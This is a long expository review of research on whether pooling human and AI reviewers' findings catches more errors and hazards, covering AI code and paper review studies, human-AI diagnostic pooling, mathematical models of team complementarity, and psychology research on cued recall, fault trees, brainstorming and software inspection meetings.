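If the two models had missed errors independently, they would have had 24 finds in common and a pooled list of about 96. The actual list had 11 fewer because the models tended to catch the same errors. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate of the total number of errors from these reviews is 56 × 64 / 35 ≈ 102, a third below the true 150. Anyone who trusted it would have thought the two reviews had caught 83% of the errors, when they had caught 57%.

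Song uses "complementary" to mean only that the two models' findings partly differ. Song also writes "we do not claim synergy", where synergy means that the pooled list is longer than expected if the models' findings were independent.

It is also unclear whether the gain came from using a different model or a better one. A single GPT-5.4 review found as many errors as two Claude reviews combined. On the 29 texts with complete data, the mixed pair found 82 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. The difference is 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 10), so it could easily be zero. Song also looked for the effect in an older public dataset of AI mistakes, where the mixed pair's gain of half a point was also indistinguishable from zero.

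The headline figures use the first of Claude's three runs, in which it found 56 errors, compared with 37 and 29 in the other two. Across all the runs, every mixed pair still found more errors than any Claude pair, with mixed pairs finding 44.7% to 56.7% and Claude pairs 30.0% to 42.7%. A bigger concern is that nobody audited by hand the program that matched findings to planted errors. It may have missed some of Claude's correct findings, because it looks for keywords from Korean error descriptions and Claude wrote 20 of its 30 first-run reviews in English.

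Studies of people and AI need the same control, and the usability inspection allows it. Merging Gemini's list of 55 defects with ChatGPT's adds 34, while merging it with the experts' adds 52. The experts therefore added 18 more defects than a second chatbot did, with half as many false alarms, but took nearly six hours of skilled work. That is probably worthwhile for a medical device, but the advantage is much smaller than comparing Gemini alone with Gemini plus experts would suggest. Adding more AI reviewers doesn't help indefinitely either, since a third model raised Song's total only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

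### What each side finds

If people and AI find different kinds of problems, a second AI cannot easily replace the people. Two studies from 2026 sorted the findings by type.

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared the official human reviews of 70 machine learning papers with the merged comments of three AI review systems. On average, 7.16 paragraphs per paper drew comments from both humans and AI, 9.03 from humans only and 14.67 from AI only. Merging the reviews almost doubles the humans' coverage, from about 16 paragraphs to 31. The average Jaccard similarity (the number of paragraphs both commented on divided by the number either commented on) was 0.23.

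A human reviewer and an AI system could comment on the same paragraph without making the same criticism. In one case, the human asked how quickly a method could retrieve results compared with its rivals, while the AI corrected the grammar. The two sides therefore agreed on specific points less often than the overlap in paragraphs suggests. Nobody checked which comments were right, so the 14.67 paragraphs that only the AI commented on may contain many real problems or few.

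The human reviewers wrote 39% of all comments but 80% of those on a paper's novelty and overall contribution. The AI systems wrote 61% of all comments, 68% of those on experiments and 65% of those on mathematics. In Nguyen and colleagues' table, the AI systems also wrote 61% of the comments on surface matters such as notation, although Nguyen and colleagues write that the systems concentrate on such matters. The figure of 9.03 human-only paragraphs covers human comments of every kind, although they describe these paragraphs as "paper-level concerns".

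The researchers also planted errors in papers. Six models together found 83.3% of the errors, compared with 71.6% for the best model alone. This test had no human reviewers and compared six reviews with one.

The other study found an even sharper division. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) examined instruction files, the plain-language documents that tell AI coding agents how to behave in a software project. A wrong sentence in such a file can mislead an agent throughout the project, and no compiler or test will catch it. The researchers sorted human and AI reviewers' comments on 1,200 proposed changes into 16 types of concern. Some of the largest differences are below, as shares of each group's comments.

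| Concern | Human comments | AI comments |
|---|---|---|
| Something is missing | 24.6% | 5.4% |
| A stated fact is wrong | 7.8% | 2.5% |
| The rule has no value | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| The rule should not exist | 3.9% | 0.2% |
| The file contradicts itself or the project | 4.5% | 11.6% |
| Spelling, layout or formatting | 2.8% | 19.0% |

(The introduction gives 24.6% and 5.4% as the shares for missing content and factual errors combined, but in the table they cover missing content alone.)

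Because these AI reviewers may not have been asked to look for deeper problems, Yang and colleagues gave three current coding agents the full project and told them to review the changes. People had raised 1,912 valid concerns about those changes. Individually, the agents raised 3.9%, 3.2% and 1.3% of these concerns, and together they raised 6.9%. Even on formatting, the most common subject of AI comments, they raised only 2 of the 76 human concerns.

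These figures show that the agents could not replace the human reviewers. They don't show how useful a merged list would be, because an agent got no credit for a valid concern that no human had raised. The researchers also found that people caught something the AI had missed in 109 of 139 AI-written files that both had reviewed. This doesn't show the value of merging either, because the researchers don't report how many files had the reverse result. An overlap of 4% could mean that the AI's list has many useful additions or that it is mostly noise. A second group of human reviewers might also have repeated few of the first group's concerns, so it is hard to judge how low 4% is without that comparison.

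### Pooled medical diagnoses

The largest study of pooling, *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025), used cases with known correct diagnoses and compared adding AI with adding another person. Its 2,133 written cases came from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise on descriptions of patients. Physicians had submitted 40,762 answers, each a single diagnosis or a ranked list. Five language models each gave their five most probable diagnoses for the same cases. No physician saw a model's answer, and the researchers formed the groups afterwards on a computer.

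They first translated every answer into a standard medical vocabulary, so that two names for the same disease counted as one. Each diagnosis then received points from everyone who had named it. With $w_j$ for the weight of physician or model $j$, and $r_j(d)$ for the place of diagnosis $d$ on that list, the score is

$$S(d) = \sum_j \frac{w_j}{r_j(d)}$$

Suppose a physician lists gout first and septic arthritis second, while a model lists septic arthritis first and reactive arthritis second. With equal weights, septic arthritis tops the merged list with a score of 1.5, followed by gout with 1 and reactive arthritis with 0.5. The researchers learned the weights from a fifth of the cases and tested the result on the rest. A correct answer in that fifth raised a source's weight, more so if the rest of the group had been wrong. The physicians all shared one weight because many had diagnosed only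 a few cases.

One physician combined with one model did better than either alone. For groups of the same size, adding either of the two best models helped more than adding another physician. Adding physicians also improved the combined answer of all five models, even though that answer alone had beaten 85% of the physicians.

Zöller and colleagues attribute the gain to people and models making different errors. Individual physicians left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 49% of cases, and the models did so in 34% to 54%. When a model missed the correct diagnosis, a physician listed it 30% to 38% of the time.

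But these figures also show that physicians and the models tended to miss the same cases. Physicians named the correct diagnosis in 51% of all cases, but in only 30% to 38% of the cases a model missed. For the best model, the published figures imply that at least one of the two lists included the correct diagnosis in about 76% of cases. If the misses had been unrelated, the share would have been 83% (1 − 0.49 × 0.34). As with Song's two AI reviewers, pooling helped, but less than it would have if the misses had been unrelated.

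A clearer difference between the errors was that when a physician and a model were both wrong, they seldom ranked the same wrong diagnosis first, whereas two models did so more often. Such disagreement helps a great deal when a scoring rule picks the answer, because votes for the correct diagnosis add up while votes for wrong ones are spread out. The Max Planck Society's press release, *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, describes "systematically different errors that cancel each other out".

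A merged risk list keeps the false alarms from both people and AI, so their errors don't cancel out. Merging helps only when people and AI miss different hazards, and the medical evidence that they do is weaker than the headline finding suggests. The size of the gain may not hold in other settings either. The platform's editors chose cases partly for their teaching value, and the researchers suspect that this makes the improvement larger than it would be in a clinic. The models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are also several generations old.

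A safety team could still use the scoring rule to decide which items on a long merged list to read first. Hazards that both sides named would come first, and those would more often be real, but hazards that only one side noticed would come last, even though they are the reason for merging the lists.

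## Mathematical models of when a team beats its better member

After a team merges its two lists, someone has to decide which items to keep. Each item is either a real hazard or a false alarm, so each decision has one right answer. Models of human-AI decisions are therefore useful here, although most were designed for diagnoses and forecasts. These models describe when a person and an AI who sometimes disagree can reach better answers together than the more accurate of the two would alone, which most teams in experiments have failed to do.

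### Where a gain can come from

Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, trace any gain to two differences between the human and the AI. One is *information asymmetry*, where they have different information. For example, a radiologist can talk to the patient, while an AI may have only the scan. The other is *capability asymmetry*, where they have the same information but process it differently.

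Hemmer and colleagues give an example in which an AI working alone gets 12 of 25 cases right and a human gets 10. At least one of them is right in 20 cases, so a team that always picked the better answer would get 8 more right than the AI alone. Hemmer and colleagues call this gain the *inherent* potential. In the other 5 cases both are wrong and only a new answer can help, so they call these cases the *collaborative* potential. For lists, the inherent potential is what merging adds to the better list, and the collaborative potential is what interaction could add beyond that.

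The team in the illustration gets 16 cases right. It solves 3 that neither party solved alone, but fails on 7 of the 20 that at least one party did. The team shows synergy because it gets 4 more cases right than the AI, but it still falls 4 short of those 20.

Hemmer and colleagues tested each asymmetry in a separate experiment. In the first, 101 participants estimated the prices of 15 houses, saw an AI's estimates, and then gave their final estimates. The AI used data such as size and location, and some participants also saw a photograph of each house.

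| Average error | Without photos | With photos |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Team | $160,095 | $148,009 |

Only the team with photos did significantly better than the AI. In the second experiment, 144 people classified 15 distorted pictures with one of two AIs. One was an ordinary AI, and the other had been trained by the researchers to do well on pictures that people find hard. The researchers chose pictures on which the two AIs tied, with 4 errors each. Teams with the specially trained AI made errors 14.6% of the time, compared with 24.7% for teams with the ordinary one. On the full test set, however, the specially trained AI made more errors on its own than the ordinary one did (33.8% against 26.7%).

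In both experiments the average collaborative effect was negative. With the photos, for example, moving towards the better estimate reduced the error by $27,860 per house, but other changes added a net $12,789. The teams gained by using the better of two existing answers, which merging already does for a list, though it also keeps the false alarms. The pictures left almost no room for new answers with the specially trained AI, but plenty with the ordinary AI. The house prices also left plenty.

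### Corrections won and lost

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) give a way to count how a team wins and loses. They record whether the human's first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer are each right (1) or wrong (0), which gives eight patterns.

| Pattern (human, AI, final) | What happens |
|---|---|
| 000 | Both are wrong, and so is the team |
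| 001 | Both are wrong, but the team gets it right |
| 010 | The human's wrong answer prevails over the AI's right one |
| 011 | The AI corrects the human |
| 100 | The AI's wrong answer prevails over the human's right one |
| 101 | The human corrects the AI |
| 110 | Both are right, but the team gets it wrong |
| 111 | Both are right, and so is the team |

Suppose first that the team always accepts an answer on which both parties agree, an assumption called Agreement. Patterns 001 and 110 then never occur, and the team beats both of its members exactly when two conditions hold:

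$$\Pr(101) > \Pr(010) \quad \text{(human correction)}$$
$$\Pr(011) > \Pr(100) \quad \text{(algorithmic correction)}$$

Human correction means that the team overrules the AI more often when the AI is wrong than when it is right. Algorithmic correction is the same condition applied to overruling the human. If the AI is more accurate than the human, human correction is enough for the team to beat both, because a team that beats the AI also beats the human.

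For example, an engineer and an AI each judge the same 100 candidate hazards. The AI is correct on 80 and the engineer on 70. Both are correct on 60, only the AI on 20, only the engineer on 10, and neither on the remaining 10. When they disagree, the team sides with the engineer in 7 of the 10 cases where the engineer is right, and with the AI in 15 of the 20 where the AI is right. The team therefore gets 60 + 7 + 15 = 82 right, two more than the AI alone, because it corrects 7 of the AI's errors and overrules 5 of its correct answers.

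If the engineer wrongly overrules the AI 8 times instead of 5, the team drops to 79 and does worse than the AI alone. The team still sides with the AI in most of the cases where only the AI is right (12 of 20) and with the engineer in most of the cases where only the engineer is right (7 of 10). Campagner and colleagues define this as *appropriate reliance*, so appropriate reliance does not guarantee synergy.

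*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) calls cases where only the human is right the "opportunity" in handing decisions to the human, and cases where only the AI is right the "risk". Here there are 10 opportunity cases and 20 risk cases. For the team to beat the AI alone, the engineer must be more than twice as likely to overrule the AI in these cases when it is wrong as when it is right.

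Without Agreement, the team's lead over the AI is 101 + 001 − 010 − 110, and its lead over the human is 011 + 001 − 100 − 110. Synergy requires both to be positive. Like the identity for $T$, these conditions only count outcomes, so they show where a team loses its advantage but can't predict whether it will have one. Checking them also requires knowing the right answers. Ferrario and colleagues point out that people know only afterwards whether a team achieved complementarity, which doesn't help them decide whom to believe at the time.

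### The dominance trap

Campagner and colleagues applied this count to seven sets of clinical data. In each, doctors gave their own diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision.

| Data | Human | AI | Team | Wrong AI overruled (101) | Right AI overruled (010) | Wrong human overruled (011) | Right human overruled (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 | 46 | 21 |
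| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 | 71 | 12 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 | 376 | 75 |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 | 184 | 61 |
| Endoscopy, colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 | 174 | 141 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 | 827 | 540 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 | 38 | 5 |

In the first four rows, the AI was more accurate than the doctors, human correction failed, and the team did not beat the AI. In the last three, the doctors were more accurate than the AI, and the team beat both. Campagner and colleagues call the failures a "dominance trap". They suggest that people can come to rely too much on a strong AI and stop correcting its mistakes.

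The counts suggest a different explanation, that the doctors relied on the AI too little, perhaps because they had already committed to an answer. In the knee study, they stuck to a wrong answer 238 times when the AI was right, but abandoned a right answer only 21 times. The other three failures show the same imbalance.

The trap could also arise from arithmetic alone. Suppose doctors keep their first answer in a fixed share of disagreements, whoever is right. When the AI is more accurate, it is right in more of the disagreements than they are, so they lose more than they gain by overruling it. The reverse is true when the doctors are more accurate. This explanation fits all seven rows without any change in how much people trust the AI.

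A team does better when its doctors can tell which of their disagreements with the AI they are right about. When the AI disagreed with them, doctors in the spinal X-ray study kept 90% of their right answers but only 19% of their wrong ones, and the team gained 9 percentage points. Doctors in the knee study kept 91% of their right answers and 84% of their wrong ones. The seven datasets come from different specialties, and some used simulated AIs, so they can't show why some doctors were so much better at this.

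### Why no fixed rule is safe

A team might try to avoid bad judgment by agreeing on a rule in advance. Suppose the engineer and the AI each state a probability that an item is real, and both are *calibrated*, meaning that, for example, 80% of the items each rates at 80% are real. The team could average the two probabilities and keep every item whose average is above 50%, or it could follow whoever is more confident.

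In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved that any fixed rule for turning both parties' calibrated probabilities into yes-or-no answers will sometimes do worse than even the less accurate party, unless it essentially always follows the same one. The rule can safely make an exception when the other party is completely certain.

Their proof includes a recipe for building the bad cases. For averaging, it gives this example of 34 items, 28 of them real:

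| Engineer's probability | AI's probability | Average | Real hazards | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 60% | 0 | 3 |
| 40% | 80% | 60% | 0 | 3 |
| 80% | 100% | 90% | 12 | 0 |
| 100% | 80% | 90% | 12 | 0 |
| 100% | 40% | 70% | 2 | 0 |
| 40% | 100% | 70% | 2 | 0 |

Both parties are calibrated. For example, 12 of the 15 items the engineer rates at 80% are real. Each party alone makes 5 mistakes, keeping 3 false alarms and dropping 2 real hazards. Averaging their ratings keeps all 34 items and makes 6 mistakes, one more than either party alone.

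A team with records of past cases could notice that an item rated 80% by one party and 40% by the other is always false. If it dropped those items, it would get all 34 right. Peng and colleagues identify learning how the two parties behave together as one way around the theorem. Independent judgments are another, but nobody can ensure that a person and an AI judge independently.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that averaging will beat both parties, but it may still do so in many real situations. The theorem also assumes that the rule for combining judgments uses only the stated probabilities, an assumption that Campagner and colleagues drop in their own model. It therefore doesn't apply to an engineer who responds to a disagreement by checking the pump drawings, because she is using information about the particular case. Her judgment isn't guaranteed to beat both parties either.

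*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) proves that if a person and a model take turns revising their predictions, and each stays calibrated given the other's latest prediction, they will come to agree and become more accurate. At worst, they could need up to 1,000 rounds per case to get within 0.1 of each other on 90% of cases, and real people may not stay calibrated that long.

### Counting the same evidence twice

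An engineer reads a corrosion report and suspects a valve, and an AI that has read the same report flags the same valve. If the engineer now feels twice as sure, that is *correlation neglect*, which means treating two opinions as independent when they rest on the same evidence.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model what this mistake costs. A person and an AI each see some of a common pool of clues about an unknown quantity. The overlap $\lambda$ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person knows how reliable each source is but ignores the overlap. Write $\tau_0$ for the information available to everyone at the start, $\tau_H$ for what the person's clues add, $\tau_A$ for what the AI's add, and $S$ for the sum of the three. The team's expected squared error is then

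$$\frac{1}{S}\left(1 + \frac{2\lambda\tau_A}{S}\right)$$

The factor $1/S$ would be the error if the sources were independent, and the bracket raises it as their overlap grows. The person's error alone is $1/(\tau_0+\tau_H)$, and the AI's alone is $1/(\tau_0+\tau_A)$. Setting $\tau_0$ and $\tau_H$ to 1, as Amin and colleagues do in their figures, gives the range of AI capability in which the team beats both.

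| Overlap | AI capability at which the team beats both (person = 1) |
|---|---|
| 25% | Above 0 and below 2.56 |
| 50% | Above 0 and below 1.41 |
| 60% | 0.40 to 1.21 |
| 70% | 0.80 to 1.06 |
| 75% or more | None |

At 60% overlap, working with an AI whose strength is below 0.40 makes the person worse, because the AI adds little new information and the person gives too much weight to what they already had. Above 1.21, the AI does better alone. As overlap grows, the range in which the team beats its better member narrows from both ends until it disappears.

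People who allowed for the overlap correctly would never do worse after seeing the AI's advice. Training people to do this, or designing an interface that separates new evidence from old, would therefore widen the range. Amin and colleagues also assume that overlap stays about the same as AI improves, because better models draw more clues from the same pool. Giving a model access to maintenance records that nobody has time to read would change that pool.

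For a risk list, the warning applies to items that both the human and the AI named. Their agreement justifies more confidence in an item only to the extent that they had different reasons for naming it.

Shared errors matter even to a perfectly rational person who doesn't know how good the AI is. Byun and Wilder (2026) proved in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* that such a person can use the AI's forecasts in a way that is guaranteed to help if the forecasts are at least somewhat informative and the AI's errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the person's. If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee requires a better AI or a less accurate person.

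Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation for models of the GPT-5 family. It was 0.216 for predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments and 0.963 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events. The ForecastBench figure may be unreliable, because the human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.514, while answering 50% to every question would have given an error of at most 0.25. They also tried prompts meant to make the AI think differently from people. Only one of 12 attempts made the correlation negative, and it asked for contrarian reasoning about the social science experiments. Asking the model to predict and correct human errors on ForecastBench raised the correlation to 0.995.

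*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* derives a limit on error correlation above which a team that combines answers according to confidence cannot outperform both its members. If both are right 80% of the time, the limit is 0.8, and it approaches zero as they become nearly perfect.

### Keeping and dropping items on a risk list

The simplest ways to combine two sets of judgments into one list are to keep every item that either side flags or only the items that both flag. Campagner and colleagues call these rules Diagnostic Alertness and Diagnostic Skepticism. In the hypothetical plant with 40 hazards, the "either" rule gives the merged list and the "both" rule keeps only the overlap.

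| List | Real hazards | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 20 | 5 | 50% | 80% |
| AI alone | 12 | 18 | 30% | 40% |
| Either flags it | 26 | 23 | 65% | 53% |
| Both flag it | 6 | 0 | 15% | 100% |

Compared with the people's list, the "either" rule adds 6 hazards and 18 false alarms. It is worth using if missing one hazard is worse than having to dismiss three false alarms, which is likely in a chemical plant.

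The "both" rule discards 14 of the 20 hazards that people found, so it is a poor way to compile a list. It is better suited to deciding which items justify an expensive response. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. After one flag, the chance of disease is 6.5%, but after two independent flags it is 83.1%. If treatment requires a probability above 50%, neither flag alone justifies it, but the two together do. This is superadditivity in the strict sense, but it disappears if the doctor and the AI make the same mistakes.

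*CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* shows the same trade-off with real chest X-rays, read separately by an emergency physician and an AI. Recall (called sensitivity in medicine) was 90.0% under the "either" rule and 45.0% under the "both" rule. The "either" rule correctly cleared 90.0% of healthy cases, and the "both" rule cleared 99.5%. The AI alone cleared 97.0%, so the "either" rule produced more than three times as many false alarms as the AI alone.

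A third option is to collect items with the "either" rule and have someone check them. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* describes a breast screening programme in which two radiologists read the scans and an arbitrator reviews flagged cases. The two readers detected 63.5% and 67.8% of cancers, and the whole process detected 74.0%. The process cleared 97.8% of healthy women, about the same as each reader alone. The readers and arbitrators were all human, but a team could check a merged human-AI list in the same way. Checking can also discard real risks, since the arbitrators detected only 91.2% of the cancers that reached them.

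Deciding whether to add a risk to a list also differs from revising a diagnosis. A doctor who disagrees with an AI has usually considered the case and reached another conclusion. An engineer who left "operator misreads gauge" off a list may not have thought of it, and could accept it on seeing it. The stubbornness that doctors showed in the clinical data may therefore be a smaller problem for lists, while accepting the AI's false alarms may be a larger one.

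The models are least helpful for the 14 hazards in the plant that are on neither list. If leaving a hazard out counts as judging it harmless, both sides have given the same wrong answer, and a team that follows Agreement can never correct it. Assuming Agreement therefore rules out interaction gains. Campagner and colleagues, who don't assume Agreement, count such gains as pattern 001. In the colorectal study, doctors reached the right answer 245 times when both they and the AI had been wrong. But they only had to switch between two answers, whereas a team listing risks has to think of the missing hazard first.

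## What psychology and software inspection say about lists and meetings

To explain how a team thinks of a hazard missing from the AI's log, Caraeni and colleagues call the log a scaffold, a starting structure that people question and extend. This explanation combines two claims. The *prompting* claim is that a ready-made list leads people to consider kinds of risk they would otherwise have skipped. The *questioning* claim is that people who must find what is missing from the list will examine it instead of accepting it. The agency's hybrid team had both the list and the duty to find what was missing, so its result can't show whether either one helps. Older experiments come closer to testing the two claims separately. None involved an AI, but they did involve incomplete lists and other people's ideas, and many compared groups with the merged lists of people who worked alone.

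### Headings help and examples can hurt

Listing risks depends partly on memory, because an engineer has to recall what broke last time and what the supplier warned about. Psychologists study a simpler version, in which people learn a list of words and later write down as many as they can. *The Many Faces of Part-List Cuing* recounts that when the words fall into categories, people remember more of them if they are given the category names. A heading such as "third-party services" might similarly help an engineer recall more risks.

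Headings for commonly overlooked hazards already exist. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) lists ways experts misjudge technical risks, such as forgetting human error, noticing slow, cumulative damage too late, and overlooking single events that disable several safety systems at once. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, for example, one fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because their electrical cables ran too close together. An AI could apply headings like these to any plant in seconds, which is the best argument for the prompting claim.

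Individual examples often have the opposite effect. When people get some of the learned words as hints, they often recall fewer of the remaining words than people who get no hints. Psychologists call this *part-list cuing impairment*. *Self-paced part-list cuing* describes it as a very robust effect that researchers at first dismissed as an artifact of the procedure. The effect also occurs when people draw on general knowledge instead of a list they just learned, which is closer to what an engineer does.

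*Part-set cuing effects in spatial memory* lists the main explanations for why hints can impair recall. The hints may come to mind repeatedly and block or inhibit the other words. Or they may disrupt the order in which people would have searched their memory. An engineer who would have gone through the plant from the tank to the pump to the valve may follow the AI's order instead and never get to the pump. However, some experiments have found that hints improve recall.

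The effect may be weaker for real hazards, since an engineer can look at drawings and walk around the plant. The memory experiments also score only the words that weren't given as hints, while a team keeps the AI's items as well as its own. The loss still matters when the team is compared with a merged list. In the hypothetical plant from earlier, people working alone find 14 hazards that the AI doesn't. If reading the AI's list first makes them forget 3 of those, they have to find 3 new ones to match the merged list. Nobody would notice the loss, because the forgotten hazards were never written down.

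An AI's risk log usually contains both headings and examples. The memory research suggests showing people the headings first, and the examples only after they have written something under each heading.

### What mechanics missed in a fault tree

Forgetting would do less harm if people could tell that a list was incomplete. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people could, using a fault tree, a diagram that sorted the reasons a car might not start into branches. The full version had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

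Some participants saw a version with three branches removed. To account for the missing branches, they should have moved those branches' share to "all other problems", but they moved only a small part of it (Slovic and colleagues).

| Participants | Branches removed | Share given to "other" | Share if they had allowed for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 ordinary participants | None | 7.8% | |
| 29 ordinary participants | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
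| 26 ordinary participants | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Expertise seems to have helped people notice the gap. The mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average, moved about 41% of the missing branches' share to "other", while ordinary participants who saw the same tree moved 16%. However, there were few mechanics, and they still overlooked more than half of the gap. The researchers describe them as almost as insensitive to it as everyone else, which is a little harsher than these figures support.

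In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start, whatever the cause. Similarly, a short AI list could make the whole project look safer to a project team.

But the participants estimated percentages and weren't asked to name the missing causes. A person who saw no branch for the starting system might have counted a faulty starter connection under "battery". The share for "other" would then be too low even though that person hadn't forgotten anything. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) separated this ambiguity from availability bias by having people generate causes in one task and sort them into categories in another. They also varied how credible the cover story was. They concluded that biased availability is a broad threat to such estimates and that ambiguity can add to it. So at least part of the fault-tree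 effect comes from people not thinking of causes that the tree leaves out.

### Making people look for the gap

The fault-tree instructions warned participants that the categories "probably don't cover all possibilities", but this didn't prevent the effect. Other attempts to make people more careful have also had limited success. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants chose the more common of two causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. The researchers gave them a 20-minute lecture on probability and urged them to match their odds to their knowledge. The participants improved somewhat but remained overconfident. When they gave odds of 50 to 1 or more, they should have been right at least 98% of the time, but they were right 83% of the time.

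Requiring people to write down missing risks is stricter than warning them that a list is incomplete, because they can agree with the warning without looking for anything. But finding omissions is hard even for people who try. In *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, Strigini (1996) reviewed the psychology of expert judgment for engineers who assess safety. He argues that experts are probably fairly good at finding errors because they look for cues that point to a flaw. An omission may leave no such cue. An expert who declares a fault tree complete is probably comparing it with trees seen before, and will notice a gap only after learning what people typically leave out.

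People can learn to notice what is missing. In the study of instruction files for coding agents described earlier, a quarter of the human reviewers' comments were about something missing. A team that knows what its AI tends to leave out could look for those things specifically. For example, "List three ways this client's existing code could break the plan" gives an engineer more guidance than "What did the AI miss?"

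The duty may also work by making people try harder. Harkins and Petty asked groups to think of uses for an object, write them on cards and drop the cards into a common box, so that nobody could tell who had written what. Some participants believed that everyone in the group had the same object, and others believed that each person had a different one. Those who thought they had an object to themselves produced more ideas. Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, attribute this to *dispensability*, the feeling that one's contribution makes no difference. An engineer told to list what the AI missed has a separate job, and so has less reason to feel dispensable than one told to "list the risks" after an AI has just done so.

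Diehl and Stroebe also describe an experiment by Bouchard, who made group members contribute in a fixed order and say "pass" if they had nothing to add. These groups produced more ideas than groups without the rule, with no machine-written text to question. This supports the earlier suspicion that the agency's hybrid team found some of its extra risks because its meeting was better run.

### Brainstorming groups and people working alone

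Lists and duties may help individuals, but that doesn't mean people should look for risks by talking together. In the 1950s Alex Osborn popularised brainstorming, in which group members suggest as many ideas as possible, build on one another's suggestions and postpone all criticism. He claimed that the average person thinks of twice as many ideas in a group as alone.

Taylor, Berry and Block tested this in 1958. Some people brainstormed for 12 minutes in groups of four, and others alone. The researchers then treated sets of four people who had worked alone as "nominal groups" and merged each set's lists, which gave the equivalent of the pooled list. The nominal groups had nearly twice as many ideas as the real ones.

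Diehl and Stroebe counted 22 such experiments. Nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of them, and there was no difference in the other 4. All 4 of those used pairs, and only one other experiment in their table did. This is mildly encouraging for one person working with one AI, since the losses seem to grow with group size.

They then ran four experiments of their own to test three possible causes. People in groups might leave the work to others (*free riding*), fear what the others will think, or lose ideas because only one person can talk at a time (*production blocking*).

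To test for free riding, the experimenters told some of 48 school students that each person's output would be assessed and told others that only the group's total counted. Students who expected a personal assessment produced more ideas, but real groups still produced fewer than nominal groups. Real groups of four produced 32 ideas under personal assessment and 24 under collective assessment, while nominal groups produced 84 and 65. The nominal groups' ideas were no better on average, but they included more good ones, 13 against 3 under personal assessment.

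Fear of judgment also reduced output. Students working alone on how to improve life in the suburbs produced 63 ideas when nobody was watching, 37 when they expected other students to see a video of them, and 31 when they thought judges were listening. But when Diehl and Stroebe created the same fear in both real and nominal groups, the nominal groups still produced far more ideas.

The last experiment isolated the effect of waiting to speak. Sixty psychology students discussed how to reduce unemployment in Germany. Some sat in separate rooms, each with a panel of lights that showed who was speaking. In two versions they could talk only when nobody else was talking, and in one of those they also heard the others through earphones. In a third version they could ignore the lights.

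| Condition | Had to wait | Heard the others | Ideas per four people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real group | Yes | Yes | 55.7 |
| Separate rooms, with earphones | Yes | Yes | 37.7 |
| Separate rooms, no earphones | Yes | No | 45.7 |
| Separate rooms, free to talk | No | No | 102.7 |
| Alone | No | No | 106.0 |

Waiting roughly halved the number of ideas, even for people who heard nothing while they waited. Talk filled only 73% of the session in the real groups, so lack of time doesn't explain the loss. Diehl and Stroebe suggest that people can hold only a few ideas in mind at once, and that while they hold on to one they don't develop the next. With only three groups per condition the figures are rough, but the difference between waiting and not waiting is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

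The table also bears on the claim that other people's ideas prompt new ones. If they do, students with earphones should have produced more ideas than those without. They produced 8 fewer, a difference that chance could explain. But these students also had to wait, which may have cancelled out any stimulation. No group heard other people's ideas without waiting, and that combination is most like reading an AI's list.

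Electronic brainstorming comes closer to it, because people type at the same time and can read one another's ideas on a screen. *Why brainstorming in groups impairs creativity* says it can stimulate ideas. But in an earlier review, *Why Groups Are Less Effective Than Their Members*, Stroebe and Diehl concluded that even the best remedies for waiting had only brought people in groups up to the level they would have reached alone. They thought people still believe in group discussion because of an illusion that groups are effective.

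### What inspection meetings add

Researchers can measure recall at least roughly in software inspections, but not in brainstorming experiments, because ideas for reducing unemployment are neither right nor wrong. In an inspection, reviewers look for faults in a design, a specification or a piece of code, then meet to discuss what they found, and the author makes repairs. The reviewers often write down their findings before the meeting, so researchers can count the findings it adds and loses.

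Votta (1993), in *Does Every Inspection Need a Meeting?*, studied design inspections at AT&T and found that only about 5% of the faults first came up at the meeting. Two later papers that he co-authored both report the 5% figure but differ on how many inspections he studied. *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives* (McCarthy, Porter and colleagues, 1995) gives 20, while *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1994) gives 50.

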